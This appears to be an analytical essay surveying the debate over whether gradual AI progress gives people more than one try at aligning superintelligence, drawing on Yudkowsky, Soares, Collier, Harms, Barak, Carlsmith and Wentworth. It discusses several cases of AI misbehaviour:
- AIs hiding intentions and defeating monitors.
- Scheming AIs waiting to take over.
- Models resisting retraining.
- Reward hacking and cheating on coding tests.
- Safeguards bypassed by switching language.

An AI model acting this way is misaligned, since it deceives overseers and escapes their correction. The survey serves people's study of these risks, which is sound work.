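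Growth in research effort could produce both new methods and rapid progress, so the two would tend to arrive together even if the new methods caused no jumps. Someone looking only at dates might wrongly conclude that each new method had caused a jump.

Byrnes expects people to discover the next paradigm, with language models as helpful tools. He says he isn't sure he would care if language models found it by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But a discovery by language models would affect how much time people had. Suppose language models find the new method, and a company runs 10,000 of them, each as productive as one human researcher. If the work divides up perfectly, they could do Byrnes's 30 person-years of research in just over a day. The main delay would then be the training run, which he expects to take a couple of weeks.

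## Whether gradual growth removes the need to succeed on the first try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that building superintelligence would kill everyone even if developers keep today's methods and capability never jumps. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that some AI will be the first that could take over the world, and that its developers will have to align it without having tested their methods on an AI in that position. If they are right, empirical alignment work can fail even when both continuity assumptions hold.

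### An option no earlier system had

Yudkowsky had already made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, where he wrote that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Joe Carlsmith quotes the passage in full in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Yudkowsky accepts there that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. He thinks that with unlimited retries they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked, but he argues that nobody can retry after a failure that kills everyone.

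In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods. In the first, Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, After, an AI or a group of AIs could do so if it preferred to. Alignment has to hold in the second period, even though developers do all their safe testing in the first.

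Those who think alignment must still succeed on the first try compare giving an AI power to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Bob could first try out as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still deny him the job, so his good behaviour there wouldn't show what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI too weak to take control has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do once it was strong enough.

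Yudkowsky and Soares consider some ways around the problem. Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, but they would only be testing an AI gullible enough to believe it. They could study an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but the prediction would depend on an untested theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more intelligent. Or they could have several superintelligences police one another, but that would also have to work the first time.

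Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, when they have strong theories and robust tools. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have neither. They add that even an excellent theory can fail outside the conditions in which people tested it. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have missed. The advance warnings were tiny, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

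### Why the argument needs no jump

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also from the supplement, discusses the speed of progress. Its argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Even if that happens smoothly, there is still a first system that could win.

Nuclear fission shows how a smooth change can have an abrupt effect. In a chain reaction, each neutron releases some average number of new ones, and adding uranium raises that number gradually. Over 1,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 if the average is 0.99, but the same process increases them to about 21 billion if it is 1.01.

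Whether an AI could take over depends on how its abilities compare with everyone else's, so a small improvement could likewise change the answer. The consequences would be enormous even though capability hadn't jumped. Yudkowsky and Soares also think intelligence itself may have thresholds, citing the leap from chimpanzees to humans, but they treat this as a reason to act soon rather than as a premise of their argument.

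Yudkowsky made this argument most briefly in a comment on Boaz Barak's 2025 post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He contrasted a stage at which people can observe their failures and learn from them with one at which failure kills the observer, and wrote that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

### Collier, Harms and the fictional AI

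Clara Collier disagreed in a September 2025 review of the book for Asterisk magazine. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one shot at aligning superintelligence. Her review originally called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows", as quoted in a forum post by Vaniver (2025). An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI gets better at AI research and so produces still better AI. The current version, *More Was Possible*, refers to a fast takeoff instead.

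Vaniver replied that the book's story contains no intelligence explosion before the takeover. Its fictional AI, Sable, decides not to improve itself because it hasn't yet worked out how to align its improved self. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, similarly wrote in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an AI that couldn't improve itself much to show that their argument didn't require much self-improvement.

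Harms also thinks Yudkowsky considers current alignment work *insufficient* rather than irrelevant. People can learn a lot beforehand and still have only one chance to succeed. If astronomers discovered an approaching asteroid very late, for example, people might have only one chance to deflect it. They would already have spacecraft and a great deal of relevant knowledge, but a failure would still be global and irreversible.

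In her reply to Harms, Collier conceded that "intelligence explosion" had been too strong. She now claimed instead that the book's argument needs a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. She pointed out that Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. She also thought that the book's case against current alignment techniques relies on their being uninformative about future AI.

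Defenders of the book answered that Sable differs from its predecessors in degree. Its basic ability is to keep looking for ways to solve a problem until one works, which real models already do when they cheat on coding tests. Sable has far more computation to think with and some general improvements from its developers. The book also mentions models from 2024 that had thoughts about avoiding retraining. One defender thought the three technical advances behind Sable were about as large as those between some real generations of models.

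Collier replied that the defenders were being inconsistent. If Sable's behaviour is a more intense version of something people have already seen, the lessons from those earlier failures should help them contain it. She also wasn't persuaded by the book's contrast between "deep" capabilities and "shallow" safeguards, because those adjectives already imply that the safeguards will fail.

The defenders had some evidence that safeguards fail after modest changes. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. The book gives a hypothetical example of a similar problem with monitoring. An alarm might detect thoughts that attribute a storm to gods throwing lightning bolts, in both English and Spanish, but miss thoughts that attribute it to electricity and air pressure. Collier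 answered that people had fixed many past failures with existing techniques, and that others came from companies' incentives. She thought the record gave more reason to fear carelessness than to think the technical problem is too hard.

Another commenter partly agreed with her. Sable does develop a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats its monitors, so the story contains a jump that a more gradual story might have left out. But the commenter thought the story was easy to repair, because an update could scramble the AI's reasoning enough to defeat the monitors without making the AI more capable. In the earlier model of failure rates, that would be a large L with a small d.

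The two sides ended closer together than they began. Harms agreed that the book doesn't show that disaster is certain, and Collier said she would agree that there is an unacceptably high chance of it. She rejects the claim that nothing anyone plans to do could work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's probability of more than 98%. One commenter added that the book's claim is about building superintelligence soon, since its authors think a much better prepared civilisation could do it safely.

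Harms seems right that having only one chance doesn't require a jump. But to show that the chance is a poor one, Yudkowsky and Soares also need a reason to think that earlier lessons will be inadequate. Christiano separated these claims three years earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn something about it from experiments and failures beforehand.

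### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit argued that the intermediate systems produced by gradual growth make the first try easier. He had raised the idea earlier in the discussion of *AGI Ruin*, where another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's argument didn't need a discontinuity, though the commenter did expect one. The argument depends on whether AI becomes useful enough to remove the danger before it becomes dangerous itself, and it could become dangerous first even if both abilities grew smoothly.

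Suppose an AI's capability has a score, and at 60 it can do something that makes the world lastingly safe from misaligned AI, such as working out how to align much stronger systems. The table shows how much time people would get to use that help before an AI could take over, for three invented values of the score at which takeover becomes possible.

| Score at which AI could take over | Growth of 10 points a year | Growth of 40 points a year |
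|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 years | 9 months |
| 65 | 6 months | About 6 weeks |
| 50 | None, because the danger comes a year before the help | None, because the danger comes 3 months before the help |

The table contains no jumps. Faster growth shortens the interval, but only the positions of the thresholds determine whether the interval exists. The commenter thought the best way to argue for an interval would be to name a specific task that would help enough and that an AI could do before it became dangerous. People could then argue about how useful and how dangerous that AI would be.

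Automated alignment research is the obvious candidate, but Bowkis and colleagues showed how hard it would be to check. If people can't tell whether the research is right, the capability level at which AI becomes useful for it might be much higher than the level at which AI first produces convincing papers.

The takeover threshold can move too. Collier argued that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success depends on what everyone else does. She also doubted that intelligence alone could replace slow laboratory experiments in developing biological weapons. In the example, suppose that once AI reaches 60, its help strengthens the world's defences enough to raise the threshold by 4 points a year. If the threshold starts at 90 and capability grows by 10 points a year, the gap closes by 6 points a year, so AI reaches the threshold in five years instead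 of three. If the threshold starts at 50, AI passes it before it is capable enough to help.

Sometimes the same skill is both useful and dangerous, as with Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. There is then no natural interval between a model becoming useful and becoming dangerous, though Anthropic created one by giving defenders access first.

### Whether earlier failures would give a warning

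Barak thinks the comparison with Bob leaves out most of what would happen before a Bob became dictator. People would give real work to many generations of Bobs. A Bob might start as an intern, then manage other Bobs, then run a town and later a province. For the first sign of trouble to appear when a Bob became dictator, all the earlier ones would have had to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which Barak finds highly unlikely. He expects increasingly large failures, which people might explain away, in which case they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

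Barak also doubts that an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after one more long training run. Someone replied that training methods often look good under light pressure and fail when developers apply more, because the model learns to exploit the measure of success. Barak agreed that techniques can get worse with scale but thought people would notice. If superintelligence needed completely different methods, he would expect it to arrive later and would worry less about current methods.

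His critics answered that earlier failures can improve monitoring, but the improved monitoring won't be decisively tested until an AI can take over. A model might have decided not to think about a takeover because it couldn't yet win. If the monitors missed the brief thought in which it decided this, later tests might show nothing wrong.

How much warning people get depends partly on how long a misaligned AI would wait before trying to take over. Carlsmith notes that the ability to take over isn't all or nothing, and that a series of AIs might each have a somewhat better chance than the last. Suppose an AI tries only when its chance of success reaches some minimum, and chances rise smoothly from one system to the next. If the minimum is 10%, people will have about a 90% chance of surviving the first attempt and learning from it, but that falls to 5% if the minimum is 95%.

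An AI might settle for a 10% chance of taking over if it expected its developers to replace it with a model with different goals. Barak argues that a model is unlikely to wait for a later generation to act on its behalf. One critic asked him to suppose that all scheming AIs were perfectly allied and didn't mind which of them took over. They could then wait, and there might be no failed attempts even if growth were smooth.

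Another participant accepted that the two periods differ but questioned how much this shows, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the new conditions matter for alignment, and the participant thought their argument was too abstract to do that. Their supporters think the conditions obviously matter, because an AI has an incentive to betray people once it can succeed and mostly has no such incentive before then.

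By 2026 the optimistic argument had become more specific. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that alignment techniques only have to carry over from one model to the next, such as from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, rather than all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. This makes each step easier, but in one of the steps AI still goes from being unable to take over to being able to.

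A critic of the essay pointed out that developers' evidence of alignment was getting weaker. Anthropic's methods rely heavily on showing that a model isn't capable enough to conceal coherent misalignment, which gets harder as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative and Gemini 4 Argon recognizes tests more often, which fits this concern, though neither finding shows that the models are misaligned.

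### Problems that more testing may not reveal

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth describes other ways testing and correction can fail. In most fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that if this works for alignment, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. Fast takeoff and deliberate deception are the best-known cases, but he doesn't think they are the most robust ones.

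In one of Wentworth's examples, an executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback works in the same way. It fixes some faults that people notice, but also favours behaviour whose faults people overlook. The AI doesn't need to be clever or intend to deceive anyone for this to happen.

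People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets a working design, and shares it online without thinking to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Asking an AI which questions to ask may not help, because people would still have to judge its answer. For example, a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could hardly tell which adviser was right if one warned that the powder would explode and the other said it gave visions of distant places.

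Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal its effects on people. Slower AI development would help with such problems, but capability continuity alone wouldn't.

Wentworth's deepest objection is that trial and error works best for goals people can measure. It is much easier to test which arguments persuade a voter to support a candidate than to test whether voting for that candidate would help create the society the voter wants. He takes this example from Christiano, and thinks that working out what people want is a central part of the alignment problem.

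Critics objected that Wentworth treats iteration as something that either works or fails. They argued that feedback training could fix some problems and hide others, and that further research might make it just good enough. Wentworth replied that such middle cases are rare, and that companies will correct visible faults for commercial reasons without help from alignment researchers. Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some support to both views, because training that resembled the blackmail test hid a wider problem that less familiar tests revealed.

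Wentworth cited the 2022 essay against Harms's proposal for building corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction. Harms returned to the question in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), which asks whether developers could start with a model that is corrigible in familiar situations and carefully improve it until it is corrigible everywhere. He called his discussion unsatisfying, and still thought that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

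### Whether there has to be a first critical try

Carlsmith questions whether people have to put themselves in a position where they must succeed on the first try. He notes that a "first critical try" isn't always alarming. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water relies on it not containing deadly poison, and couldn't learn from being wrong, but the risk is tiny. People also landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising in conditions similar enough to teach them what they needed. The worrying claim about AI is that practising in safer conditions won't teach people enough.

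He defines the critical moment as the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would have to happen | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI takes over without help from other AIs | People can try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
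| Coordination | Several AIs work together to take over | Harder, because people may need AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because preventing communication between AIs isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each failure |

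Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever having a unilateral advantage. Gradual growth should help, because no system is likely to get far ahead of its rivals. But it could make other kinds of advantage harder to avoid. If people rely on AIs for cybersecurity, oversight and defence, those AIs may collectively become powerful enough to take over, even though none could alone. They wouldn't need to plan together. A war might make many of them see an opportunity at once, or one might rebel and others join in.

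One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that anyone can usefully reason about such AIs in advance. Someone in the 1950s who heard that everybody would depend on a phone assistant for directions might have imagined the assistants conspiring to send everyone the wrong way, which Siri can't do. The reader thought that by the time AIs could coordinate a takeover, people might understand them well enough not to worry. This assumes that understanding will keep up with capability, which Wentworth doubts.

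Another reader thought Carlsmith's definition left out the most likely danger, which is that people could start a process they won't or can't stop. Each improvement in AI would make human control more of a competitive disadvantage, and people might lose control before any AI, or group of AIs, could take it from them.
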